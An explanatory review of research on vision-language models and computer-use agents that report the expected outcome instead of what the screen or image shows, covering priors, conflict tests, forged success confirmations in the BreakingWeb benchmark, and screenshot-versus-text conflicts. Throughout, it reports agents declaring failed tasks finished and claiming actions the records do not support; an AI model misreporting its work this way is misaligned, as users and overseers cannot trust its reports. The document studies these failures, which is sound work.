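# When AI agents, robots and medical image readers report what they expect instead of what is there

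## How a model can report what it expects instead of what it sees

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. People use these models to operate web browsers, plan the work of household robots and draft radiology reports. In all three jobs, the models make the mistake of describing the usual case when the image shows an unusual one. For example, a browser agent clicks "Save" and reports that the record was saved, even though the page rejected the form. A robot planner that has to clean up after dinner in a kitchen without a dishwasher begins its plan with opening the dishwasher. A reporting model given a chest X-ray with a small abnormality writes that the lungs are clear.

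*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) calls the browser error a belief failure, meaning that an agent declares a run finished although at least one required change is missing. The other two errors have older names. The X-ray report leaves out something that is present, an error called omission, while the robot's plan relies on something that is absent, which is called fabrication.

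### From picture to words

A vision encoder, a neural network for images, divides the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The converted patches and the question's tokens form one sequence. Each layer of the language model computes a new list of numbers for every token. *CueClash* (2026), a study of how models judge depth in pictures, calls such a list a hidden state, the standard term. From the final hidden state, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

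Each word of the answer depends on the picture, the prompt and what the network learned in training. Training rewards the network for giving high probability to the words that came next in an enormous body of text, so whatever usually comes next becomes probable. A model's prior is what it would expect before it processes the image. The prompt can also suggest a prior. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) uses "language prior" more narrowly, for the statistical patterns that a model memorised while training on text. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes a model that connected "logitech" with "nano receiver" despite the picture, probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

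Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this pull in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*. They gave five models captions with a gap, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a photograph in which the women play soccer while some men play volleyball. Without the photograph, a model may well fill in "volleyball". The score is the text-only probability of the model's own guess, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the right word, so a score near 1 means a strong pull towards the guess. Across 2,839 captions, all five models made more wrong completions when the score was higher. Fang and colleagues add that much of these models' usefulness comes from the same prior expectations, so suppressing them would also remove knowledge.

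### When the usual outcome is the better bet

Bayes' rule shows why a prior is worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's clicks work 95% of the time. The screen looks unchanged after 10% of the successes, because some pages save quietly, and after 90% of the failures. The agent clicks and the screen looks unchanged. The probability that the click failed is then

P(failure | unchanged) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32.

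An unchanged screen is nine times as likely after a failure as after a success, but the odds of failure are still only 9:19, so success is about twice as likely. Suppose the agent then checks again, for instance by reloading the page and searching for the record, and gets a result that is 20 times as likely after a failure as after a success, whatever the first screenshot showed. The odds of failure rise to 180:19, a probability of 90%.

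Whether a second look is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If it settles the question, it is worthwhile whenever carrying on after an unnoticed failure would be more than about three times as bad as spending the effort to look (1 divided by 0.32). It is unnecessary for scrolling a news page but nearly always worthwhile for a bank transfer or a chest X-ray, where an agent that skips it is at fault for not looking again, even though it was reasonable to expect success.

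In logarithms the rule becomes a sum. The prior contributes −2.9, the unchanged screen +2.2 and the second check +3.0, and a positive total favours failure. Real models do something close to this sum, as Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found with four small models and 2,765 questions. Each question came with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. The experimenters blurred the picture and replaced words in the passage, step by step, and predicted the model's preference with

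log-odds = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence).

Barua and colleagues measured each kind of evidence by giving the model only the passage or only the picture. They then fitted only the two weights, on cases where at most one source was damaged. On new cases with both sources damaged, the formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. It also explains why text so often prevails, even though two of the four models gave more weight to visual evidence. A passage states its answer outright, and on undamaged inputs its evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the picture's. We learn less about the prior from this experiment, because it was measured but not varied on its own.

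### Three places where the error can enter

A model may give an answer that fits its expectation and contradicts the image because it misread the image. For example, an icon may be too small, or a line on a scan too faint, for the detail to reach the model's hidden states in usable form. *AgentSynth* (2025), a benchmark of computer tasks, lists poor understanding of screenshots among the recurring failures of its agents. Without usable evidence from the image, the model answers from its prior, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The natural remedy is to zoom in or use a better encoder.

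In other cases the model reads the input correctly, but the expected answer outweighs that reading. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested this with recoloured objects such as a blue banana, which some models call yellow. For ten models, they measured the distance between the hidden states for the blue banana and those for an ordinary one, which indicates how strongly the model registers the change. The distance was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered correctly, whereas misreading should have made it smaller. The average distance for right answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that for wrong ones, and the difference was not statistically significant in six of the ten models. Across the seven models of similar size, success correlated with the margin between "blue" and "yellow" at the last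 layer.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also copied hidden states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run, and 60 to 84% of the answers changed from the picture's colour to the usual one. This shows that the answer depends on those states, but it doesn't explain why the model made its original errors. They tried to reduce the errors by shifting the hidden states in early layers, which raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points.

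A model can also hold the right information without reporting it, even where no strong expectation competes with it. *CueClash* had models draw maps of scenes and, separately, trained a probe, a simple regression that estimates a known quantity from a model's hidden states. The probe recovered far more about depth than the drawn maps showed. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a starker gap on rendered scenes in which vertical position was a misleading cue to depth. A readout from the model's object representations was right on 99.0% of these scenes, while the model's own answer was right on 42.8%. A sharper image would presumably help little here, but asking for the missing item by name or changing the form of the output might help more.

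However, a good probe score is not enough to show that the vision-language model knew the answer. A probe is a separate model trained to find that answer, and *From Perception to Integration* (2026) warns that a readout alone cannot establish that the vision-language model will use the information.

The share of errors that arise at each of the three places probably varies a good deal with the task. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models on edited images of animals, such as an ostrich with three legs, and asked how many legs each animal had. When the models gave the usual number, a probe had assigned the true number a probability above 50% in at least one middle layer in 49.8% of cases for a small model and 62.5% for a larger one. In many of the remaining cases, the models may simply have misread the image.

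Results from Fang and colleagues' captions support the same conclusion. Before asking each model to fill the gap in a caption, they asked it step questions: is soccer being played, are the women playing soccer, are the women playing volleyball? When a model answered every step question correctly, it completed the caption wrongly in only about 2 to 10% of cases, and somewhat more often where the prior was very strong. More often, the errors began in the step questions. In cases where the model stuck to its text-only guess, it correctly answered "no" to the volleyball question only 16 to 30% of the time, although it mostly answered the soccer questions correctly. But the correct answer to the soccer questions is always "yes", and these models tend to say "yes", so some of those correct answers may reflect that tendency rather than recognition of soccer.

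### Taking the image away

In the removal test, a model answers the same questions with the image replaced by a blank one or left out. If its accuracy stays about the same, it didn't need the image to answer them. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) introduced 500 questions about parts and wholes. Six models scored 67 to 95% on them with the image and 66 to 95% with a uniform grey rectangle instead, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a model used the image.

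Other questions need the picture. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images or video and 6.6% without. In three attempts at each task without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, which is consistent with lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

Benchmark scores have to be corrected for guessing before they can be compared. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance level from a model's blind and sighted accuracies, then divides the blind result by the sighted one. For one small model, blind accuracy was 83% of sighted accuracy on one benchmark and 85% on another before the correction, but 27% and 66% after it. Zhou and colleagues instead blur the picture in seven steps and count only answers that never change. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would produce an unchanging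 answer once in 128 tries. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, about half the answers stayed the same through the strongest blur, and more than 90% of those were scored as correct.

A right answer without the image does not prove that the model ignored the image when it was there. An experienced radiologist could guess "normal" for an unseen film and be right most days, but she would still read the film if she had it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as a proxy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) replaces the image in medical questions with a random one from the same benchmark. Unlike a blank image, this detects a model that responds to the general look of a scan rather than to the particular scan.

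Removing the image does show directly whether a model will report that it lacks the evidence to answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) offered seven models an explicit "unknown" option. With no image, six chose it in 0% of cases, to the nearest percent, and the seventh in 11%. Models will even describe medical scans that nobody supplied, the behaviour *MIRAGE* (2026) is named after.

### Making image and expectation disagree

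The conflict test alters a picture so that the usual answer becomes wrong. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw the pictures for a few seconds scored 98.9% on the ordinary ones and 97.5% on the altered ones, so the altered parts were clear enough to see. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave exactly the usual count, whereas poor counting would have produced a range of wrong answers.

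The models fabricated missing parts more often than they omitted extra ones. They gave the usual count 64 to 67% of the time when the edit had removed a part, and 22 to 36% of the time when it had added parts. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising the bird in the picture is enough to prompt the usual answer. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised accuracy on the altered ones to only 53.8%.

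The form of the question strongly affects the results of this test. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five models "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They scored 100% on ordinary animals and about 25% on altered ones. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and 0%. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason, so the smaller drop they found is more trustworthy.

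Models do not always favour what they expect over what they see. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The right answer is red, but accuracy fell to between 18 and 56% because the models often reported the blue in the picture. Even in the banana experiment, the picture's colour prevailed in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Models may follow the picture more often for colour than for a missing leg mainly because colour covers the whole object, while a missing leg is a small absence. A conflict test therefore measures the balance between sight and expectation for one kind of detail, usually in synthetic images. It cannot by itself show whether a model misread the image or read it correctly but gave more weight to what it expected.

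When an agent misreads the screen, the error also affects what it does next. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, on screenshots paired with contradictory text listings of the page's elements. In 120 such conflicts, the model clicked the wrong element 65% of the time when what it said was on the screen matched the listing, and 26% of the time when it matched the screenshot.

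## Browser agents that accept a false sign of success

When a browser agent reports that an order went through, the website's database shows whether it did. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* describes BreakingWeb, a benchmark that Yin, Guan and colleagues built around this check. They host copies of seven kinds of website on their own machines: email, shopping, a discussion forum, share trading, hotel booking, online courses and a patient portal. An agent attempts each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once on a site that the researchers have changed. The instruction and starting data stay the same, so the difference between the two results measures the effect of the change.

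Each task specifies which database entries the agent must produce and which data it must leave alone. The score is

score = weighted share of the required entries produced − penalties for forbidden changes,

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent that marks four of them scores 0.8 but fails, because a pass requires a score of 1 and no penalties. The agent's own account of its work has no effect on the score.

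The changes act at four layers of the website. At the seed layer, the experimenters add misleading content before the page loads, such as a phishing email or a product almost identical to the right one. At the server layer, they alter the stored data, for instance by scrambling dates or hiding a label the task relies on. At the network layer, they interfere with traffic between page and server to delay a reply, return an error or forge a confirmation. At the client layer, inside the browser, they can make a button ignore the first click or cover it with an invisible overlay. About 60% of the changes use one layer, and the rest combine two or three.

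Yin and colleagues included a change only if it met five rules, two of which matter most here. First, the agent must be able to detect the change from signs in the page, from an error code or by reopening a form, because otherwise success would depend on luck. Second, a competent user must still be able to finish the task with a few extra actions. The other rules require that the change is the same every time, tests one main skill and resembles a fault that real websites have.

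### A false confirmation, step by step

One family of changes, which the benchmark calls fabricated success, works at the network layer. When the agent clicks a button and the page sends a request to save something, the experimenters' software blocks the request and returns code 200, the standard web code for success, along with what looks like a real record. In a more conspicuous version, the page also displays a green "Saved" banner. After a set number of forged replies, the software lets requests through. In one shopping task, the first two attempts to add an item to the cart fail this way, so an agent that checks the cart and retries whenever the item is missing will succeed on the third attempt.

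Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent in the study, had to return an item it had bought on the shopping site. On the normal site, it filed the return and passed. On the changed site, it submitted the return and the software sent back a forged success code (200). The agent then declared the task finished after 5 of its 40 permitted actions, without checking the order's status. The database contained no return, so the run scored 0.

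A longer trace from the share-trading site is less clear-cut. Gemini had to sell its worst-performing shares and spend the proceeds on the best performer. At step 4 the site returned a genuine error, and the agent sensibly switched to another order page. From step 11 the software returned forged success codes, but with the order status "pending". At step 22 the agent reported that it had sold all 92 shares of one fund and submitted an order for 79 shares of another stock. All eight checks failed. A pending status is consistent with having submitted an order, but not with having sold the shares. The agent therefore already had evidence against its report, whereas in the returns task it would have had to look for it. Nobody tested whether the model registered the word "pending" and overrode it or failed to use it.

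This second trace also seems to conflict with the rule that every change be recoverable. According to the case description, the forged replies continue on all later attempts and the stored data never changes, so even a careful agent would have no way to finish. Yet the scorer penalised the run for an unexpected new order, so at least one request seems to have reached the server.

### Results for the six main agents

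The six main agents combine models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026 with browser-use, an open-source library that converts web pages into text. Their pass rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The average fall is still 16.6 points if a score of 0.5 counts as a pass, so near misses don't explain most of the drop.

| Agent | Pass rate, normal site | Pass rate, changed site | Belief failures, as share of classified failures | Runs declared finished that had failed (changed site) |
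|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 70.8% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 73.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 76.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 82.7% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 61.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 78.5% | 58% |

Yin and colleagues also report that the agents failed about half of the tasks they had solved on the normal site. That figure probably overstates the damage, because agents don't reliably repeat their successes. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on other tool-using tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. The fall in the average pass rate avoids this problem because chance failures affect both conditions.

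The four Gemini and GPT agents declared the task finished in 99 to 100% of their runs on changed sites, so the last column of the table is roughly their failure rate, not a separate measure of overconfidence. A user can therefore learn almost nothing from their declarations about whether a task succeeded. The two Claude agents declared the task finished in only about 65% of runs, but they were hardly more accurate when they did.

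Of the six agents' 3,114 runs on changed sites, 504 involved fabricated success, and 354 of those (70%) failed. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% across models and was highest for GPT-5.4 mini. The other runs on changed sites failed almost as often (67%), so the 70% alone doesn't show that forged confirmations are especially harmful. The drops in pass rate from the normal site are more informative. When tasks were grouped by the complications they happened to contain, pass rates fell by 4.8 points with decoys alone, 51.5 points with silent failures alone and 57.1 points with both. But the groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap may come from the tasks themselves.

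The best evidence that forged confirmations cause failures comes from a smaller experiment that varied the number of forged replies from zero to three. For all three agents tested, the pass rate fell as that number rose.

### How the experimenters classified the failures

Belief failures made up 75% of the six agents' failures. A program assigned this label by checking each run's final action and the database. It then searched the agent's last piece of reasoning for words such as "saved", "submitted", "confirmed" or "done". It classified runs with one of these words as "misleading success" and those without as "premature finish". Both count as belief failures.

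The keyword search is crude. It puts "I have submitted the form" and "I have finished this task" in different categories, though they mean much the same thing. It also doesn't account for negation, so a thought containing "not saved" would match. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the split is brittle and rely only on the combined category, which doesn't depend on the keywords.

Even the combined category is broader than its name suggests, because it can include agents that never claim success. An agent that used the ordinary completion action to admit that it couldn't place an order would count as a belief failure. It would avoid the label only by using a separate action that declares the task impossible. About 82% of the belief failures had a success word in the last thought, which suggests that honest admissions are a minority, but the keyword search is too imprecise to show how small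 a minority.

A run can also count as "misleading success" without a false confirmation. In another published trace, Claude Opus 4.7 had to buy the best-value product with a five-star rating. The experimenters had added several near-identical decoys, and Opus bought one of them and reported that it had ordered the highest-rated item. The site had recorded the order correctly, so the mistake was in choosing the product. Belief failures made up 81% of the classified failures on tasks that mainly tested whether the agent could pick the right item, compared with 73% on tasks that mainly tested whether it checked its work. Runs from the fabricated-success family can account for at most about a quarter of all belief failures, although forged replies also occur in other families, as in the share-trading task.

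The 75% also leaves out 250 failed runs that fit none of the program's categories, mostly because the agent never declared the task finished. All 250 came from the two Claude agents, which were by far the slowest of the six, so many of these runs probably hit the time limit. If we include these runs, belief failures make up 66% of all failures for the six agents together, 43% for Opus and 49% for Sonnet. Stopping too early is still the most common way for these agents to fail, but it accounts for less than half of the Claude agents' failures.

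### Agents that work from screenshots

The six main agents received only a text listing of each page, so their errors can't have come from misreading an image. They either drew wrong conclusions from the text they had or made wrong assumptions about text they never fetched.

Yin and colleagues also tested three of the models with screenshots only. Of these agents' classified failures, 57% were action failures and 42% were belief failures. In nearly all the action failures, the agent repeated the same action at least five times in a row. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, belief failures made up 71% of classified failures with text and 28% with screenshots, while the share of action failures rose from 3% to 72%.

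These results don't show that screenshots make an agent more careful about declaring success. On the normal sites, Gemini passed 72% of the tasks with text but only 28% with screenshots, so it often got stuck before it had anything to declare. When the three screenshot agents declared a task finished on a changed site, they were wrong 65 to 94% of the time. Most of GPT-5.4's failures were belief failures even with screenshots. The screenshot agents were also instructed to consider, before every action, what the previous action had done and whether they had reached the goal. To do that from images, an agent must judge what changed between two screenshots, a skill that BreakingWeb does not measure separately.

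### Is it a mistake to trust the message?

A "Saved" banner is evidence, and usually good evidence. Suppose again that 95% of an agent's clicks work, and that the page displays "Saved" after 99% of real saves and 2% of failed ones (all invented numbers). The probability that the save failed, given the banner, is

P(failure | "Saved") = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.001.

An agent that trusts the banner would be correct about 999 times in 1,000. In the fabricated-success runs, the experimenters deliberately make the banner false, and the agent cannot tell that it is on such a site. An agent that answers wrongly there may have read the page correctly and drawn the usual conclusion, so the error doesn't show that it ignored the page in favour of what it expected. The altered pictures of animals were different because the correct answer was visible in the image.

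Real services sometimes return success when something has gone wrong. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes tests of altered values for 71 input settings at 27 software vendors. Silent failures occurred in 44 of the 61 tests where the rules for allowed values existed only in prose, and in none of the 111 where a machine could check them. Most of these failures involved requests that the service couldn't handle as written, whereas BreakingWeb drops valid ones. The results therefore support the view that false confirmations are realistic in general, but they don't show how often a shop or bank loses a correct order while displaying "Saved".

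Agents also claim success when nobody has planted a false message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled requests such as refunds and flight changes. In 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, the agent claimed to have completed an action when the records did not support that claim. The share was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also act on the system and check whether a fix had worked. Advani suggests this may have reduced false claims, but the telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

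A worked example in *PrimBench*, the documentation of an earlier version of BreakingWeb, has no false message either. An agent has to star an email. It clicks the star, the server returns an error, and the star on the page doesn't change. The agent reports "Done" anyway. The unchanged star is weak evidence of failure, but the report matches what usually happens after a click. This is much closer to an error caused by a prior than the forged return confirmation is. BreakingWeb's belief-failure rate counts both kinds of error together, along with wrong purchases and incomplete work, so we can't use it to work out how much each contributes.

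Kraishan's experiment helps separate the two by changing the replies agents get from their tools. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 59%, and they also reported problems in 27% of trials where nothing was wrong. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to error messages than to the content of replies. That fits the BreakingWeb results, but some of the wrong values would have fooled a careful person too. For example, the experiment shifted numbers by 20 to 60%, and a price that is 20% too high may not look odd without something to compare it with.

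### What a competent user would do

Yin and colleagues argue that a competent user would check the relevant page again before declaring the task finished, and would then see that the item is missing. The agents could have done this, and their prompt told them to verify that the task was complete before sending the final message. The argument doesn't require the banner to be untrustworthy, because the stakes of a return or a share sale justify the check even if the banner is nearly always right. This seems sound for most of the forged confirmations. It is weaker where the experimenters also make the site serve outdated data, because the first check may then fail to show an item that was saved successfully.

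The human results give the argument some support. People attempted 140 of the tasks, chosen evenly across the seven sites and five levels of difficulty. On their first attempt, they passed 76.4% of tasks on the normal sites and 66.4% on the changed ones. When they immediately repeated the task, the gap narrowed from 10.0 points to 5.7, with pass rates of 80.7% and 75.0%. On tasks that mainly tested checking, their pass rate dropped by 10 points to 85%, while the six agents' rates dropped by 25 to 39 points. The median person also made 27% more clicks, keystrokes and other inputs on first attempts at changed sites, as one would expect from people who check and retry.

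Yin and colleagues compare the agents' drops with the 5.7-point drop on people's repeat attempts and conclude that the agents lost three to five times as much. But the agents had no memory of an earlier attempt, so people's first attempts are the fairer comparison, and the agents lost about two to three times as much as people did on those. The agents' figures also come from all 519 tasks. An easier selection of tasks probably doesn't explain the gap, though, because Opus and Sonnet dropped by about 27 points on a balanced subset of 140 tasks, more than on the full set.

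The size of the human drop is also uncertain because differences between people could affect the comparison. Four research assistants made the main recordings, and none did both the normal and changed versions of the same task, so they couldn't carry over what they had learned. Their first-attempt pass rates on normal sites ranged from 60% to 89%, a far wider gap than the 10 points between the two conditions. When other people repeated 35 of the recordings, the two results on the repeat attempt agreed on pass or fail only 69% of the time. The finding that people cope better than these agents still looks reliable, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

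The prompt in BreakingWeb already asked agents to take a second look, with limited success. There was no run without that line, so it is unclear how much worse the agents would have done. Kraishan made that comparison using two versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that a line asking the agent to check each result had no measurable effect on how often it noticed problems.

Giving the agent another turn may work better. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, gave agents small tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and in one condition faked the result of their final check. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, left the right files and records in all 24 runs, but it met the full requirements, which included a genuine check, in only one. Gupta then added a simple verifier, a program that kept its own record of what had really run instead of relying on the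 agent's account, and did not let the agent stop without a current check. When the program sent a neutral message to take one more turn, the agent met the full requirements in 23 of 24 runs. In Gupta's main comparison, which covered several kinds of fault, a more detailed message that listed unfinished steps and gave instructions lowered the same model's success rate by 8.3 percentage points relative to the neutral message, because the model tended to give up when it got a message from the site to wait. The detailed message made no clear difference for two other models.

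## Whether agents can tell what a click changed

Another turn helps an agent only if it can tell what its last action did. When an agent operates a computer by sight, its software takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as a click or keystroke, and the software carries it out and takes a new screenshot for the next decision. The agent usually gets no video of what happened in between. Unless the software also supplies text about the page, the agent can learn what a click changed only by comparing screenshots.

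### Why the new screenshot can mislead

A screenshot shows only part of a computer's state. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) distinguishes what is visible from the files on disk, the running programs, the task itself and hidden settings such as keyboard focus. After an agent presses the keys for "save", the only visible difference may be one character in the window's title bar. An agent that overlooks this character cannot tell whether the file was saved. A blinking cursor also changes the screenshot, but that change is irrelevant.

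The screenshot may also be out of date. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source programs that let a language model operate a screen. In one program, the tool that presses keys reported success before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot showed the screen as it was before the keypress. In another, the agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked where it saw the send button, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was not sent.

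Many of these programs lack the check that would catch such an error. Shao and colleagues found that in 26 of the 40, the agent could keep repeating an action without checking whether the screen had changed. Skyvern, a browser agent they examined separately, contained a helper function that performed an action and returned "completed" without looking at the page again. The 335 failures don't show how often a typical run goes wrong, because the researchers found most of them by taking 99 confirmed faults and searching the other programs for the same ones.

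Some screens change while the model is computing its answer. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes four errors that can result. The evidence can disappear before the agent observes it (missed), or the agent can act on an old screenshot when a newer one is available (stale). The screen can also change after the agent commits to an action (invalidated), or the action can arrive after the deadline (late).

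Chen and Wang isolated the effect of a stale screenshot by having a model click a balloon that drifted across the screen. They kept the response time constant and varied only which screenshot supplied the click's coordinates. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the original screenshot always missed and clicks based on the newest one always hit. Restarting the model on a newer screenshot did not solve the problem, because the balloon kept moving during the extra computation. At 2 pixels per second, the original click hit in all 100 trials and the restarted model missed in all 100.

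The model missed the balloon because its picture was out of date. It had located the balloon correctly in that picture, so sharper vision or a weaker prior would not have corrected its aim. A statement can be grounded, meaning that it agrees with the latest observation, and still be false if that observation is old. In office work, a slow-loading page is probably a more common cause of this error than a moving object.

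### Putting three screenshots in order

Pillai and colleagues tested whether models can follow changes on a screen when the pictures have no faults. People did office tasks on a Linux desktop while a recorder captured ten frames a second and logged every click and keystroke. The researchers used these recordings to build 2,013 test items, which they gave to eight models in July 2026.

In 463 of the items, the model receives three shuffled screenshots, labelled A, B and C, and must put them in chronological order. The screenshots may be seconds or minutes apart. In 105 of these items, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, and the model must reject it and order the other two. The model is not told whether there is a decoy. There are six possible answers without a decoy and six with one (three choices of decoy times two orders), so a random guess has a 1 in 12 (8.3%) chance of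 being right.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, ordering 65.1% of the ordinary items exactly right and, in a different setting, 65.7% of the items with a decoy. On the items with a decoy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 identified the decoy 97.1% of the time but got the whole answer right only 51.4% of the time. So when it found the decoy, it put the remaining two screenshots in the right order about 53% of the time (51.4 divided by 97.1), hardly better than guessing.

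Recognising that a screen belongs to another task seems to be a different skill from working out which of two screens came first. When the researchers added the task's instruction to the prompt, the models identified decoys 6.9 percentage points more often on average, but their score for ordering the ordinary items exactly fell by 2.2 points. More reasoning effort made little difference.

Two of the weaker models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, often copied the order in which they received the pictures. The answer A, B, C made up 38 to 46% of their errors, while C, B, A made up only 2 to 6%. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the two answers about equally often when it was wrong. Pillai and colleagues had balanced the labels so that A, B, C was right no more often than any other order.

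This copying is a small example of a model using a prior in place of missing evidence. Pictures usually arrive in the order they were taken, so a model that can't work out the order from their content assumes they are in that order. This would do no harm in a normal run, because the software supplies screenshots in sequence. For the same reason, a model's correct account of a sequence in a normal run is weak evidence that it compared the screens.

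### Naming the action between two screenshots

The other 1,550 items test a single step. The model receives one screenshot from just before an action and one from about a second later. It must decide whether the action was a click, a drag, a scroll, text entry or a keyboard command, and give details such as the coordinates or the text. Pillai and colleagues score each type of action with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

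For clicks, precision is the share of the model's "click" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real clicks it identifies. The best F1 was 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags (0.75 in the detailed results).

Clicks made up 70.8% of the items, which inflates the first figure. A model that always answered "click" without looking at either picture would have a precision of 0.708, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.83. Its F1 for every other action would be zero. Keyboard commands were harder to identify than drags. The best F1 for them was 0.66, and no model named the exact keys in more than 46.4% of cases. One such command, saving a file with a shortcut, may change almost nothing on the screen.

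However, these results do not show whether a model would notice a click that did nothing, which is when an agent most needs to doubt itself. The reviewers removed pairs in which the second picture did not clearly reflect the action, and pairs that fitted more than one action, so all the remaining pairs show an effect. "Nothing happened" is also not among the five possible answers.

The removals reduced the candidate pairs from 2,732 to 1,550. For the 43% that were removed, a person who saw one picture from before and one from after could not tell which single action had taken place. An agent that gets only two pictures faces the same difficulty. It knows which action it attempted, but that knowledge also leads it to expect a particular result.

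### When the page's text contradicts the screen

Many agents receive a text listing of the page's elements along with the screenshot. The software captures the two separately, so they can disagree if the page changes in between. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, also from July 2026, measures which of the two a model follows. It uses 735 probes prepared from real web, phone and desktop screens, each a question about a single detail, such as the label on a button.

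In 120 of the web probes, the experimenters left the screenshot alone and changed one value in the listing. One button was labelled "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the listing. Each model answered once from the screenshot alone and once with both sources. The Perception-Fusion Gap is

PFG covers only the probes that the agent reads correctly from the screenshot alone. It is the fraction of those probes that the agent answers with the listing's value when it has both the screenshot and the listing.

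The published rates for GPT-5.4 correspond to 111 correct readings out of 120 from the screenshot alone. When the model also received the listing, it gave the listing's value on 57 of those 111 probes, so its gap is 0.51. Across seven models, the gap ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. Two people who received the same screenshots and listings followed the false listing only 3% of the time.

Because the formula counts only probes that the model could read, a high gap is good evidence that a model can see correctly and still report something else. A model might have guessed the label from the rest of the page, so the experimenters repeated the check with a tight crop of the element. The crop changed the gap by at most 0.06 in the four models they rechecked. In one of these models, they also blanked the tokens that spelled the false value. The answer reverted to what was on the screen in 63% of cases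 where the model had followed the listing, compared with 3% when they blanked the same number of random tokens.

They also found natural disagreements between text and screenshot on live websites. A program saved the page's text, waited for a ticker, clock or counter to change, and then took the screenshot. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, followed the outdated text on 38 to 88% of 42 probes. When the text only described an element in different words from its visible label, the models followed it on at most 8% of probes. Apparently the models copy the text mainly when it contains a plausible value for what they have to report.

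Stale text can also lead to fabrication. For 114 elements that appeared in a phone app's listing but not on its screen, three of the four models reported the element as visible 75 to 99% of the time. The largest model did so only 19% of the time, although it was among the worst on outdated tickers and clocks. These figures measure how models respond to stale text, not how often agents receive it, because the experimenters added the waiting time on purpose.

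### Supplied text is not the same as an expectation

The false listing in these probes is evidence supplied to the model, like a forged "Saved" banner. An agent that merely assumes its click worked has no such evidence, so the Perception-Fusion Gap is not an estimate of how often agents assume success.

Following the listing is sometimes right. When the experimenters blurred the relevant part of the screenshot and left the listing truthful, accuracy rose from roughly chance without the listing to between 95 and 100% with it. The models' mistake was to rely on the listing about as much when the screen was legible.

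The remedy also differs, because a developer can refresh the text, delete it or mark it as unreliable. Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source reduced its gap from 0.51 to 0.05. Warnings helped far less with the altered animal pictures, where the errors came from learned expectations.

Even with supplied text, an instruction may correct what an agent reports but not what it does. In tests where agents had to act by choosing an element from the listing, four models still chose the falsely labelled element 92 to 97% of the time after being told to prioritize the screenshot. Two agents that act by giving screen coordinates followed the listing only 2 to 7% of the time.

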